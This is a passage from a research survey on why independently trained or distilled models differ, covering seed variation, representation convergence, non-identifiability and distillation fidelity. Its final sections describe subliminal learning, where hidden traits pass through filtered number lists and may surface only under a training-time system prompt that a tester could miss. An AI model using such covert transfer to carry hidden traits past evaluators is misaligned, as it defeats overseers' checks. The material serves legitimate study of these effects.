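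The skill appeared abruptly, when several attention heads began to focus on the relevant earlier tokens. To test whether this was the cause, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first saved version of a model that had the skill and inserted them into the version saved just before. The earlier version could then do most of what the later one could. Larger models seem to be more reliable at such tasks because they learn the necessary attention patterns sooner.

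Zhao and colleagues found a similar effect of size in their Qwen experiment. At the data mix where runs of the half-billion-parameter model split into two groups, all 80 runs of a model three times larger scored around or above chance. They also trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 seeds for each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. Making the networks larger gradually raised the share of runs that succeeded. A developer who trained one network per size could mistake this gradual rise for a sudden jump in ability.

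On the question-forming task from the previous section, however, larger models disagreed more than smaller ones. When 90 per cent of the informative training sentences supported the correct rule, most three-layer models scored around 70 per cent on unambiguous questions. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero.

Two models that each score 70 per cent can disagree on at most 60 per cent of yes-or-no questions, while a model that scores 100 per cent and one that scores zero disagree on every question. The typical pair of six-layer models agreed, so greater depth could reduce average disagreement while making the worst case more extreme. Larger models disagreed less where the small models had failed to learn something. Where two rules fit the training questions, each larger model followed one of them consistently, but the random seed still affected which one.

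### Do large models share one representation?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the stronger hypothesis that capable models come to organise information in the same way even if their designs and training data differ. They called it the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. A representation here is the list of numbers a network computes for an input at one of its layers. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but acknowledges that researchers disagree about what the representations are converging towards.

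The answer depends heavily on how one measures similarity. Local measures list an input's nearest neighbours in each model and count how many appear on both lists. Global measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA) compare the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making networks deeper or wider can by itself raise scores on existing measures. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly shuffled data.

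After the correction, the global convergence largely disappeared. Models still agreed substantially about which inputs are neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours are. For example, two models might both place a photograph of a cat next to other cats but arrange cats, lorries and trees quite differently. Gröger and colleagues call their more modest claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

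Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction itself can remove a global trend if researchers apply it to the highest score found across many layers. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similar representations would not by themselves show that the models had found a single underlying reality.

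Even if representations converge, the models' answers may not. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that their representations were similar but their reasoning differed. The similarity was greatest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Untrained models were also more alike (CKA 0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so part of the similarity must come from their design. CKA is one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found unreliable without correction, which makes the size of that gap hard to interpret. But the BERT models with nearly interchangeable lower layers support the broader point.

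### Models at the frontier

Small models are cheap enough to train repeatedly. In *From Parallels to Divergence*, Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) trained three copies of GPT-2-small, a 2019 model, for each of 96 artificial languages, 288 in all. Developers rarely publish repeated pretraining runs of their largest models because each run is expensive. To avoid that expense, Zhao and colleagues replaced only the last layers of Qwen.

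Van der Wal and colleagues describe a set of larger runs in which Madaan and colleagues trained ten copies of Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, from different seeds on 210 billion tokens in 2024. Madaan and colleagues did not release the intermediate versions. Zhao and colleagues cite the work by Madaan and colleagues as evidence that performance on shifted inputs can vary substantially between runs even at larger scales.

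Some evidence supports extrapolating from small models. Van der Wal and colleagues found that measures of how representations develop during training followed nearly the same course at all five model sizes, with average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. A statistical model fitted to the 31-million-parameter runs could also identify the two outlier runs at 410 million parameters from their nearly complete training records, though one fitted to the 14-million-parameter runs could not. But the largest of these models is only about 30 times the size of the smallest, and a model with 410 billion parameters would be a thousand times larger still.

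Comparing frontier models from different companies does not isolate the effect of the seed, because the models also differ in data and design. Repeating the fine-tuning of one pretrained model costs less than repeating the pretraining, but as the BERT experiments showed, it misses the variation due to the pretraining seed.

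## Would unlimited data leave only one model?

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue mathematically in *Position* that even unlimited data would not force language models to agree. They study autoregressive models, which write one token at a time by giving every possible next token a probability based on the text so far. Even with infinitely many training sequences, they say, two such models can share the lowest possible test loss and still behave differently.

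Even with unlimited data, equally well-fit models may differ in three ways. They may respond differently to prompts that the training distribution never produces, or to those it produces extremely rarely. They may also compute the same function with different weights, in which case they behave differently only after further training.

### Prompts that never occur

Let p be the target and q the imitator. The KL divergence between the sequences they write is a sum over every possible beginning s of a sequence:

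KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) · KL( p(next token | s) ‖ q(next token | s) ).

Here p(s) is the probability that a sequence from the target starts with s. Training on the target's text lowers this sum, since the usual next-token loss equals the sum plus a constant. If p(s) is zero, even a large mismatch after s adds nothing to the sum. Reizinger and colleagues call this functional non-identifiability.

The example is a small artificial language, aⁿbⁿ, whose sentences are ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Two rules define it: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a follows a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, and no continuation can fix that, so its probability is zero. Given this prompt, one model might add "bb" to make the numbers equal, while another might stop immediately. Both models can have a KL divergence of exactly zero from the language.

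The grammar doesn't specify how to continue "abaa", so neither model is wrong. But if the training text comes from another language model, an imitator can be wrong, because the original model would continue "abaa" in some definite way. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this problem with a story. Bob has a language model, and Charlie alters a piece of text so that Bob's model could never have written it. Alice has seen only the model's ordinary output and must predict how the model will continue the altered text.

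Alice can't learn how Bob's model handles altered text from more samples of its ordinary output, so her prediction depends on which explanations she favoured to begin with. Mészáros and colleagues suggest weighting each explanation by 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. The choice of weights continues to affect her predictions for altered text however much data she collects, although it stops mattering for ordinary text. No computer can calculate K in general, so the proposal is a standard for rational prediction rather than a method Alice can carry out. Her prediction could also be wrong, since Bob's model may not follow the simplest rule.

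Reizinger and colleagues tested how trained models complete such prompts. They trained small Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on aⁿbⁿ sequences of up to 256 letters. The test prompts were the 251 eight-letter strings, out of 256 possible, that cannot begin a grammatical sentence. They counted how often a model's completion made the numbers of a's and b's equal, a behavior they called rule extrapolation.

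They also trained two more groups of models with an extra loss on ungrammatical prompts. In the adversarial group, this loss rewarded completions that left one letter too many. In the oracle group, it rewarded completions that made the numbers equal. The extra loss applied only to the completions, so it did not train the models to write ungrammatical prompts.

| Training | Loss on aⁿbⁿ | Numbers made equal, average | Range |
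|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 33.9–62.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |
| Oracle | 0.0199 | 83% | 63.4–100% |

The average for normal training covers 20 random seeds. The three losses differ slightly, in the same order as the success rates. But the gap between normal and adversarial training is smaller than the standard deviation among the normal runs (0.0011), so a single model's loss would be weak evidence of which kind of training it had received.

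Changing the design of the network also changes the completions. Mészáros and colleagues trained several designs on the same language, with five seeds each, and four of them completed grammatical prompts perfectly. On ungrammatical prompts, the Transformer made the numbers equal 66 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for xLSTM, 38 per cent for LSTM and 30 per cent for Mamba, three designs that process text through a running memory. A model that picked tokens at random would manage 15 per cent. The Transformer had the highest test loss of the four, at 0.022 against 0.019, so a developer who chose by loss would have rejected the design that extrapolated best. (Mészáros and colleagues recorded the highest accuracy each run reached, which may be why their Transformers did better than those of Reizinger and colleagues.)

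The Transformer did worse in another language, where a sentence is a row of b's followed by an even number of a's. LSTM and xLSTM kept the number of a's even on every ungrammatical prompt, while the Transformer did so on only 7 per cent. The Transformer also failed on most grammatical prompts, although its loss was 0.039 against 0.037 for the other two. That failure shows that a small difference in loss can be a poor guide to whether a model follows a rule, but it is not an example of non-identifiability on impossible prompts.

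### Prompts that almost never occur

It is hard to find a text that nobody could write, so the target may give every sequence some probability, however small. If it does, no term in the sum has a weight of zero, and an imitator with a KL divergence of exactly zero must match the target after every prompt. The data then leave only one possible pattern of behaviour. Reizinger and colleagues accept this, but object that real training never reaches exactly zero and that a model very near zero can still lack an important property of the target. They call such a property ε-non-identifiable, where ε is the small divergence that remains.

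Suppose that a certain type of prompt occurs once in a million sequences, and that the imitator's completions there are 10 nats of KL divergence from the target's. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural ones.) That is a drastic difference. If the target always gives the same answer to such a prompt, the imitator gives that answer about once in 22,000 attempts. Yet if the two models match everywhere else, the average divergence is only

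10 / 1,000,000 = 0.00001 nats per sequence.

A test set of 100,000 sequences has about a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one such prompt. A developer would need about three million sequences for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one, and would then have to notice it among the small mismatches that a real imitator has across all prompts. If users later send that type of prompt one time in a hundred, the average divergence rises to 0.1 nats, which is 10,000 times its value on the training distribution.

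A large training set helps, since a billion sequences would include about a thousand of these prompts, and the imitator may well learn from them. But learning them lowers the loss by only 0.00001 nats, so whether it does depends on the training procedure, and the usual test would probably not reveal a failure. The comparison of Pythia seeds showed a milder form of this problem, where the average divergence hid lasting differences on rare tokens.

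Reizinger and colleagues apply the same reasoning to in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt without changing its weights. Given "Gandhi was Indian" and "Jefferson was American", a model can infer that it should complete the next name with a nationality. In 2022, Xie and colleagues proved that this ability arises in an idealised setting where each training document has a hidden topic and its words are generated by a hidden Markov model (the process with unseen states described earlier). A model that perfectly matches the distribution of these documents will give the right answer once the prompt contains enough examples.

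The proposition of Reizinger and colleagues is that matching it almost perfectly is not enough. Choose any divergence ε, however small. For every sufficiently large number of examples n, there is a model within ε of the training distribution that gives the wrong answer to prompts with n examples. The proof takes the perfect model and swaps the order of its two most probable answers on exactly those prompts. Such a prompt needs a separator after every example, and in ordinary documents separators rarely fall so regularly. Its probability is therefore at most cⁿ, where c is a number below 1 that limits how often a document can move to a separator. The divergence is at most about

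log 2 · cⁿ.

With c = 0.5 and 20 examples, this is less than 0.000001 nats.

The result depends on Xie and colleagues' assumptions, including that documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which is not true of real text. It is also narrow, because the altered model goes wrong only on prompts with exactly n examples, and a failure at another length would require another model. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, even small Transformers with a loss slightly above the minimum do learn in context, which they take as a sign that training has a helpful inductive bias. Their proposition shows that a low loss can't be the whole reason for this ability, but it doesn't estimate how often training would produce a model without it.

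### Different weights, same function

Two models can also agree on every possible input and still have different weights, which Reizinger and colleagues call parameter non-identifiability. This makes no difference to someone who uses the models as they are, but it can matter after further training. Gradient descent updates the weights, so two models that start with the same function but different weights can end up with different functions.

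A model with four weights is enough to show how. Let it compute

f(x) = u1·v1·x1 + u2·v2·x2.

In model A, u1 = 10, v1 = 0.1, and u2 and v2 are both 1. In model B, u2 = 10, v2 = 0.1, and u1 and v1 are both 1. Both models compute x1 + x2 for every input, so no test of their outputs could tell them apart.

Suppose both models are then fine-tuned, in small steps, on a single new example where x1 and x2 are both 1 and the right answer is 3. Each step changes a product u·v at a rate proportional to u² + v², which is about 100 for the uneven pair and 2 for the even one. Model A therefore makes nearly the whole correction through x1 and ends at about 1.98·x1 + 1.02·x2, while Model B ends at about 1.02·x1 + 1.98·x2. Both now answer 3 on the new example, but if x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, A returns about 1.98 and B about 1.02.

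Liu and colleagues point out that a large network could reproduce a small one exactly by copying its weights and setting the rest to zero. A linear probe trained on such a copy would do no better on later tasks than one trained on the small network. Yet standard training of the large network produced the better models described earlier. A developer who wants to test a further-training method on an imitator before using it on the target therefore can't rely on matching outputs alone.

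### Close predictions and different representations

Matching outputs do reveal something about a model's internal representations, provided that the match is exact. Many models, including autoregressive language models, turn an input x into a list of numbers f(x), called an embedding. They also have a list g(y), called an unembedding, for each possible answer y. The probability of y is then

p(y | x) = exp( f(x)·g(y) ) / Σ exp( f(x)·g(y′) ),

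with the sum running over all possible answers y′. Take two such models whose embeddings are equally long and use all the available dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that if the two give identical probabilities for every input and answer, then one model's embeddings are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. Anything that a linear probe can read from one model, it can therefore read from the other.

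Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues showed in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) that this guarantee disappears as soon as the match is only approximate. They constructed pairs of models that arrange the answers differently in space, although for each input both models give the highest probability to the same answer. They then lengthened the unembeddings, which raises the probability of that answer in both models. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats, but the linear similarity of their embeddings never exceeded 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

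KL divergence misses the difference because both models give the affected answers very low probability. Two image classifiers may both assign nearly all the probability to "cat" for a photograph, while one ranks "dog" second and the other "lorry". If those second choices have a probability of one in a million, swapping them hardly changes the divergence, but the models can still arrange the categories quite differently internally.

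The evidence from trained networks is less striking. Nielsen and colleagues trained image networks on CIFAR-10 and compared two with nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18. In one, the embeddings of lorries lay between those of cars and ships, and in the other, between those of cars and horses. The linear similarity between the two networks' embeddings was 0.55. But the KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1 nats, so their predicted distributions were not close, and the comparison doesn't test the theorem directly. The embeddings also had only two dimensions, which is few for separating ten categories. In a separate experiment on simulated data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

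A follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, proposes a stricter comparison. A logit is the score f(x)·g(y) before the model converts it to a probability, and the squared logit distance adds up the squared differences between two models' logits, averaged over inputs. A small logit distance does guarantee similar embeddings. A small KL divergence guarantees a small logit distance only if neither model ever gives an answer a probability below some positive number τ, and then only through the bound

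(logit distance)² ≤ (4·(log τ)²/τ) · KL.

For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The multiplier is therefore at least 23 million. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that the bound is too weak to be useful in practice, and they show that it can't be improved much.

This affects distillation, where developers usually train the student to minimise KL divergence from the teacher. In experiments on images, students trained this way could match the teacher's predictions but still lose concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher. Students trained to match the teacher's logits preserved these concepts better. This method requires access to the teacher's logits, so it can't be used when the target is a human, who has no logits. Rare prompts also remain a problem, because the logit distance is still averaged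 over the training distribution.

### Constructed examples and trained models

Much of this argument relies on models built to demonstrate the point. The adversarial Transformers scored zero because their extra loss rewarded failure, and the altered in-context learner exists only in a proof. Among the normally trained Transformers, success on ungrammatical prompts ranged from 34 to 63 per cent. The runs did differ, but by much less than the loss permits.

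Ordinary training can produce a sharper split when the data leave two rules open. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined 79 Transformers on the question-forming task described earlier, where the training data fit both the first-auxiliary rule and the correct one. All 79 had perfect accuracy on ordinary test sentences. On sentences where the rules conflict, they separated into two groups, one for each rule. The researchers had excluded from the training data the sentences that would have decided between the rules, but some such sentences occur in natural English. Unlimited English text would therefore count against the first-auxiliary rule, by an amount that depends on how often those sentences occur.

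Training can also fill a gap correctly. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained small Transformers to predict a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change between 0 and 1 according to a fixed rule. The rule was XOR, which sets a cell to 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. Gray withheld one combination of inputs from direct training. Changing any single input reverses the answer, so every closest neighbour of the missing case has the opposite label, and Gray proves that methods that predict from similar examples must get it wrong. The Transformers could still recover the missing case. Gray presents this as proof that such learning is possible and leaves open when it happens in large language models.

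Addition gives a less encouraging result. The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined a function, "quus", that agrees with addition on every sum a person has ever done but gives 5 for larger numbers. No finite record of sums can show which function the person was following. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning* (2026) applies the puzzle to language models and reports that every model tested was nearly perfect on sums like those in training but collapsed on longer ones. Because the models failed together, a check for disagreement between them might have found little. The paper also warns that some tests of shifted inputs stay too close to the training distribution, where small Transformers can remain accurate even though they fail sharply further out.

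Many different models could imitate the same original, and evidence is missing on which of them training tends to produce. Reizinger and colleagues raise the open question of what would happen if someone trained a Transformer so that it can't learn in context, then trained a second Transformer to imitate it. The second might inherit the deficiency, or its own inductive bias might restore the ability. If prompts that test this ability are rare enough, the second model could have a very low imitation loss in either case.

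## Does a model trained on a target's outputs reproduce the target?

When the target is itself a model, researchers can test whether the student reproduces its teacher by giving both any input, including kinds that neither was trained on, and comparing the answers. In most work on distillation, researchers have instead tested whether the student is accurate, because developers usually want a small model that performs well and don't mind how closely it resembles the larger one.

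### Fidelity and accuracy

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a student's accuracy from its fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match the teacher's. The two can conflict, because a perfect copy repeats all the teacher's mistakes and so can't be more accurate. Students with the same design as their teacher are often more accurate than it, which is possible only because they copy it imperfectly.

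Stanton and colleagues measured fidelity on n test inputs in two ways:

agreement = (1/n) · Σ 1[teacher's top label for xᵢ = student's top label for xᵢ]

average divergence = (1/n) · Σ KL( teacher's probabilities for xᵢ ‖ student's probabilities for xᵢ )

Agreement depends only on the label each model ranks first, while the divergence depends on the probabilities of all the labels. The students trained on a version of the divergence, computed on the distillation data. The researchers divided all the logits by a temperature τ before comparing the probabilities. A temperature above 1 flattens the teacher's probabilities, so the student also learns how the teacher ranks the less likely labels.

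Two models can agree on most inputs because both are accurate, even if neither copied the other. Suppose three networks, trained separately, are right on 55, 75 and 95 per cent of a test set. The first can agree with the third on at most 60 per cent of inputs, while the second must agree with it on at least 70 per cent. This difference comes from the second network's higher accuracy, since neither network was trained to copy the third.

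To allow for this, Stanton and colleagues trained a control student using the same distillation procedure but a second, independently trained teacher. If the control agrees with the first teacher as often as the real student does, the real student's agreement comes from being right about the same inputs and is little evidence that it copied that teacher.

### Digits and photographs

Distillation worked well on an easy task. Stanton and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small network, on only 200 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, which left it wrong on about 15 per cent of the test images. They then distilled it into a network with the same architecture, using the 60,000 MNIST training images and up to 698,000 images from EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters. With enough images, the student agreed with the teacher on more than 99 per cent of the test set.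 It must therefore have reproduced nearly all of the teacher's mistakes, so the two networks didn't agree just because both were accurate.

The same approach failed on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The teacher and student were both ResNet-56, a much larger network. Agreement between them rose as Stanton and colleagues added more artificial photographs to the distillation data, but it stayed below 80 per cent. The student's accuracy fell as agreement rose, because the student had started out more accurate than its teacher.

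They also tried an ensemble of five ResNet-56 networks as the teacher and compared many ways of varying the training photographs. Cropping and flipping them gave 84.5 per cent agreement between student and teacher at a temperature of 4. The best policy, which blended pairs of photographs, reached about 86 per cent. But control students trained on a different ensemble often agreed with this one nearly as well. Much of the 86 per cent agreement would evidently have occurred without copying this particular teacher.

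Fidelity was also low on other datasets. The next table gives results for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and for ImageNet.

| Test data | Networks in the teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| Film reviews | 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |

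Larger ensembles were easier to copy, perhaps because averaging smooths out the probabilities of unlikely labels. Limited capacity doesn't explain the mismatch between students and teachers. A student with the same architecture as its teacher could match it exactly by having the same weights, and doubling the students' depth raised agreement by only 2 or 3 points.

### Too little information or too hard a search

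A student model that does not reproduce its target is evidence of multiplicity only if it fits its training data about as well as a faithful student would. Otherwise, it has failed to fit the target outputs it was trained on. Stanton and colleagues found both kinds of cases.

When cropping and flipping were the only augmentations, ResNet-56 students matched their teachers almost perfectly on the distillation data but disagreed with them on 15 per cent or more of the test photographs. Matching the teachers on the distillation data was therefore not enough to reproduce them. The students were learning from the same photographs on which the teachers had trained. The teachers labelled nearly all of these correctly and with high confidence, so their top labels carried little information about how they differed from other accurate networks.

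A student should learn more about its teacher from photographs the teacher was not trained on. Stanton and colleagues split the training set in half, trained teachers on one half, and distilled them into students using that half, the other half, or both. Students that saw only the half new to the teacher matched it better than students that saw only the teacher's own half, though they were less accurate. The best agreement between student and teacher was still only about 85 per cent.

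More varied data created the other problem, because the teacher's labels are harder to fit when half of them concern photographs unlike those it trained on. With 50,000 artificial photographs added, agreement on the distillation data itself dropped to 95 per cent. With rotations, vertical flips and colour changes combined, it dropped to 60 per cent for a single-network teacher. Yet this combination gave better agreement on test photographs than several policies that the students had fitted more closely. More varied data rule out more of the students that differ from the teacher, but also make it harder for training to find one that matches it.

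Stanton and colleagues examined the search problem in ResNet-20, a smaller network that could not match its teacher even on ordinary training photographs. They changed one component so that two networks with identical weights would always give identical answers. A perfect student was then certain to exist, since the teacher's own weights give the lowest possible distillation loss, but training did not find it. Students agreed with the teacher on 78.95 per cent of the training photographs after 300 passes through the data and 83.3 per cent after 5,000. Switching to another common training algorithm reduced agreement. The students' loss never became low, so although they are poor copies, they are not examples of unfaithful copies with low loss.

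What did help was a head start. Stanton and colleagues began training from a mixture of the teacher's final weights θt and random weights θr:

θs = λ·θt + (1 − λ)·θr.

With λ at 0.25 or less, the student settled in a different loss basin from the teacher and disagreed with it about many photographs. At λ = 0.375, with the same data, the student ended in the teacher's basin, so the loss suddenly fell to its minimum and agreement rose to nearly 100 per cent. But this remedy requires the finished teacher's weights, and someone who has those can copy them directly. It can't be used when the target's weights are secret or when the target is a person.

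### Right answers by another route

Stanton and colleagues attributed most of the low fidelity they saw to the difficulty of optimization, with identifiability as a secondary cause. They studied classifiers, whereas a language model also writes out its reasoning, which can be compared with the target's as well.

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled models from the Qwen-2.5 and LLaMA-3 families. The students had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the largest teacher had 14 billion. Some students learned from the teacher's written answers and others from its token probabilities, in one case partly on text the student had written. The tests covered 19 tasks in mathematics, common sense and instruction following.

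Agreement was the share of questions on which student and teacher gave the same final answer. Ramesh and colleagues measured reasoning fidelity with BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts the word sequences two texts share. The table shows the Spearman rank correlation between each measure and student performance on the six mathematics tests.

| Mathematics test | Agreement and performance | Reasoning fidelity and performance |
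|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | −0.63 | −0.25 |
| SVAMP | −0.37 | −0.07 |
| GSM8K | −0.33 | 0.01 |
| AQuA | −0.18 | −0.09 |
| SingleEq | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| AddSub | −0.09 | 0.01 |

If students did well by copying a good teacher, these numbers should be positive. None is clearly so. The negative correlations between agreement and performance on MultiArith and SVAMP are statistically significant, although the summary at the front of the paper describes the mathematics correlations as insignificant. On common sense, the correlations between agreement and performance ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, and none was significant. (The paper uses "performance" both for a student's score and for its gain from distillation, so it is not certain which of the two these figures describe.)

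When Ramesh and colleagues added heavy random noise to the teacher's logits, the mathematics score of one half-billion-parameter student fell from 55.87 to 5.85 per cent. So the students' improvement depended on the teacher's signal, even though the best-performing students were not the ones that reproduced it most closely.

This is at most suggestive evidence about multiplicity. The correlations pool students of different sizes and with different teachers, and do not compare them at equal imitation loss, so part of the mismatch may be failure to fit. BLEU also gives a lower score to a student that takes the same steps but words them differently. Ramesh and colleagues partly address this by checking BLEU against a measure of similarity in meaning, which gave almost the same ranking (a correlation of 0.97). But both measures compare written explanations, and neither shows how a model arrived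 at its answer.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Students can also pick up traits that are not referred to in the distillation data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues used a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before a conversation, to tell a language model that it loved a certain animal, such as the owl. They had this teacher continue lists of numbers and filtered out anything except numbers. Then they fine-tuned the original model, without the prompt, on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's far more often than before the fine-tuning. They called this subliminal learning, and found it when teacher and student shared a base model but not when the two had started from independent weights.

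A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let θ0 be the shared starting weights and g the gradient of the loss that the teacher is trained to reduce (its task loss). Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into the resulting change in some unrelated outputs. The teacher takes one small step, to θ0 − a·g, which moves its unrelated outputs by −a·J·g. The student, still at θ0, now takes a small step to match those outputs. Gradient descent on the squared mismatch moves its weights by −a·b·Jᵀ·J·g, where a and b are small positive numbers. To a first approximation, the student's task loss therefore changes by

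g · (−a·b·Jᵀ·J·g) = −a·b·|J·g|².

A square can't be negative, so the student's task loss falls or stays the same, even though the student was not trained on the task. If the student had started from other weights, its g and J would differ from the teacher's, the product would no longer be a square, and the loss could rise or fall.

Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a single step. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, extend it to many steps, where the square remains as one of several terms. They also show that more of the signal reaches the student when there are more unrelated outputs. Their analysis assumes that the student and teacher stay close in weight space.

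In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested the idea on handwritten digits, using a set-up from Cloud and colleagues. The network has ten outputs for the ten digits and three spare ones. The teacher learns to recognise digits with the first ten, and its spare outputs change only because they depend on the same earlier layers. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns to match the teacher's three spare outputs, using only images of random noise. Across 100 seeds, the students recognised 55.28 per cent of real test digits on average, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

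Kitkana and Arora then repeated the training with one change. At each step they computed t, the gradient of the student's loss on real digits, and removed from the distillation gradient d whatever part pointed the same way:

d − (d·t / |t|²)·t, whenever d·t is positive.

That part was tiny. The cosine between the two gradients averaged 0.0075, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Removing that part did not visibly change the curve of imitation loss, but the students' accuracy on digits fell to 10.14 per cent.

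This is a clear case of multiplicity, because two sets of students imitate the teacher's spare outputs equally well but only one set can read digits. The other set exists only because the researchers had the digit labels and used them to steer training away from the teacher's ability, much as the adversarial Transformers in the previous section existed because of an added loss. Without this steering, training moved students only part of the way towards their teacher, and by very different amounts, with individual students scoring anywhere from 26 to 76 per cent.

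Stanton and colleagues seem to contradict this. They trained some ResNet-20 students from the teacher's initial random weights and others from unrelated random weights, with ten trials of each. Agreement with the teacher on test photographs was 77.1 per cent for the first group and 77.2 per cent for the second, although the first group's internal representations were slightly more like the teacher's.

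Two differences probably account for this. The first is how far the teacher had moved during training. The digit teacher took about 245 training steps, whereas Stanton's photograph teachers, on the standard settings, took about 39,000, and after that many steps a calculation based on small steps from a common start is a poor guide. In the language experiments, the common start is a finished model, and the teacher is that model with a prompt or some brief fine-tuning. The student therefore begins close to its teacher's final weights, as Stanton's students did when they suddenly became faithful. The second difference is how weak an effect the experiments could detect. The digit students had no other source of information about digits, so even a weak pull towards the teacher was visible against a baseline of 10 per cent. Stanton's students were already learning from the teacher's labels for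 real photographs, so a weak extra pull could easily make no visible difference.

### How much must the two models share?

The original finding suggested that subliminal learning needs a common starting point. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, show that this requirement is too strict. They used small Pythia and OLMo models for which they could vary one factor at a time. Some released Pythia models were supposed to differ only in their starting weights but did not, so the researchers retrained them. In each pair of models, a teacher with a preference for one animal wrote number sequences and a student trained on them. Control students trained on sequences from a teacher with no such preference.

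The table gives the share of students whose probability of naming the animal was higher than every control's. The last column gives the median gain among those students alone.

| Teacher and student (Pythia, unless stated) | Students above every control | Median gain among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
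| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance would rarely produce even the smallest of these effects, so some transfer happens between quite different models. But within the Pythia family, it is usually a small fraction of the transfer between copies of one model. Tang and colleagues report that their strongest results across Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites other work in which traits passed between models when the teacher answered questions on a broad range of subjects. Such answers can carry more meaning than a list of numbers.

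The advantage of a shared model disappeared when the student wrote continuations of ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Preferences passed between models with different starting weights and different training data about as well as within one model. But in a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, transfer dropped sharply once Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from the loss. To a large extent, the student was learning the preference through ordinary imitation of the teacher's probabilities for the animals' names.

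Researchers disagree about how the numbers pass on the teacher's preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that the teacher's prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Undoing the student's change along that direction removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. The same concept corresponds to different directions in different models, which would explain why transfer between them is weak. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) attributes the link between animals and numbers mostly to accidents of a particular model's weights. Adding the same random noise to the teacher's and student's weights, which should create more such accidents, made the preference transfer 1.9 times as strongly in one model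 and 1.3 times as strongly in another.

The effect is also fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it depends on LoRA, a low-compute fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, and that it vanishes when all the weights are trained. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA is not strictly necessary. More important for anyone testing a copy, Nief and colleagues found that the trait may appear only in a context seen in training. In one experiment they fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, always with a system prompt saying that the model was ChatGPT. With that prompt, 97.9 per cent of its answers about favourite animals mentioned wolves, up from a baseline of 8.9 per cent. With Qwen's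 usual prompt, only 0.9 per cent did, so a tester using that prompt would have concluded that nothing had passed from teacher to student.

A student that acquires a trait may still not have the teacher's version of it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can move further towards a related trait than towards the teacher's own. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that nearly all the teachers in these studies liked the thing they were tested on. The experiments therefore can't distinguish a student that has learned to love owls from one that has only become more likely to mention them.

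### Abilities that don't show in the outputs

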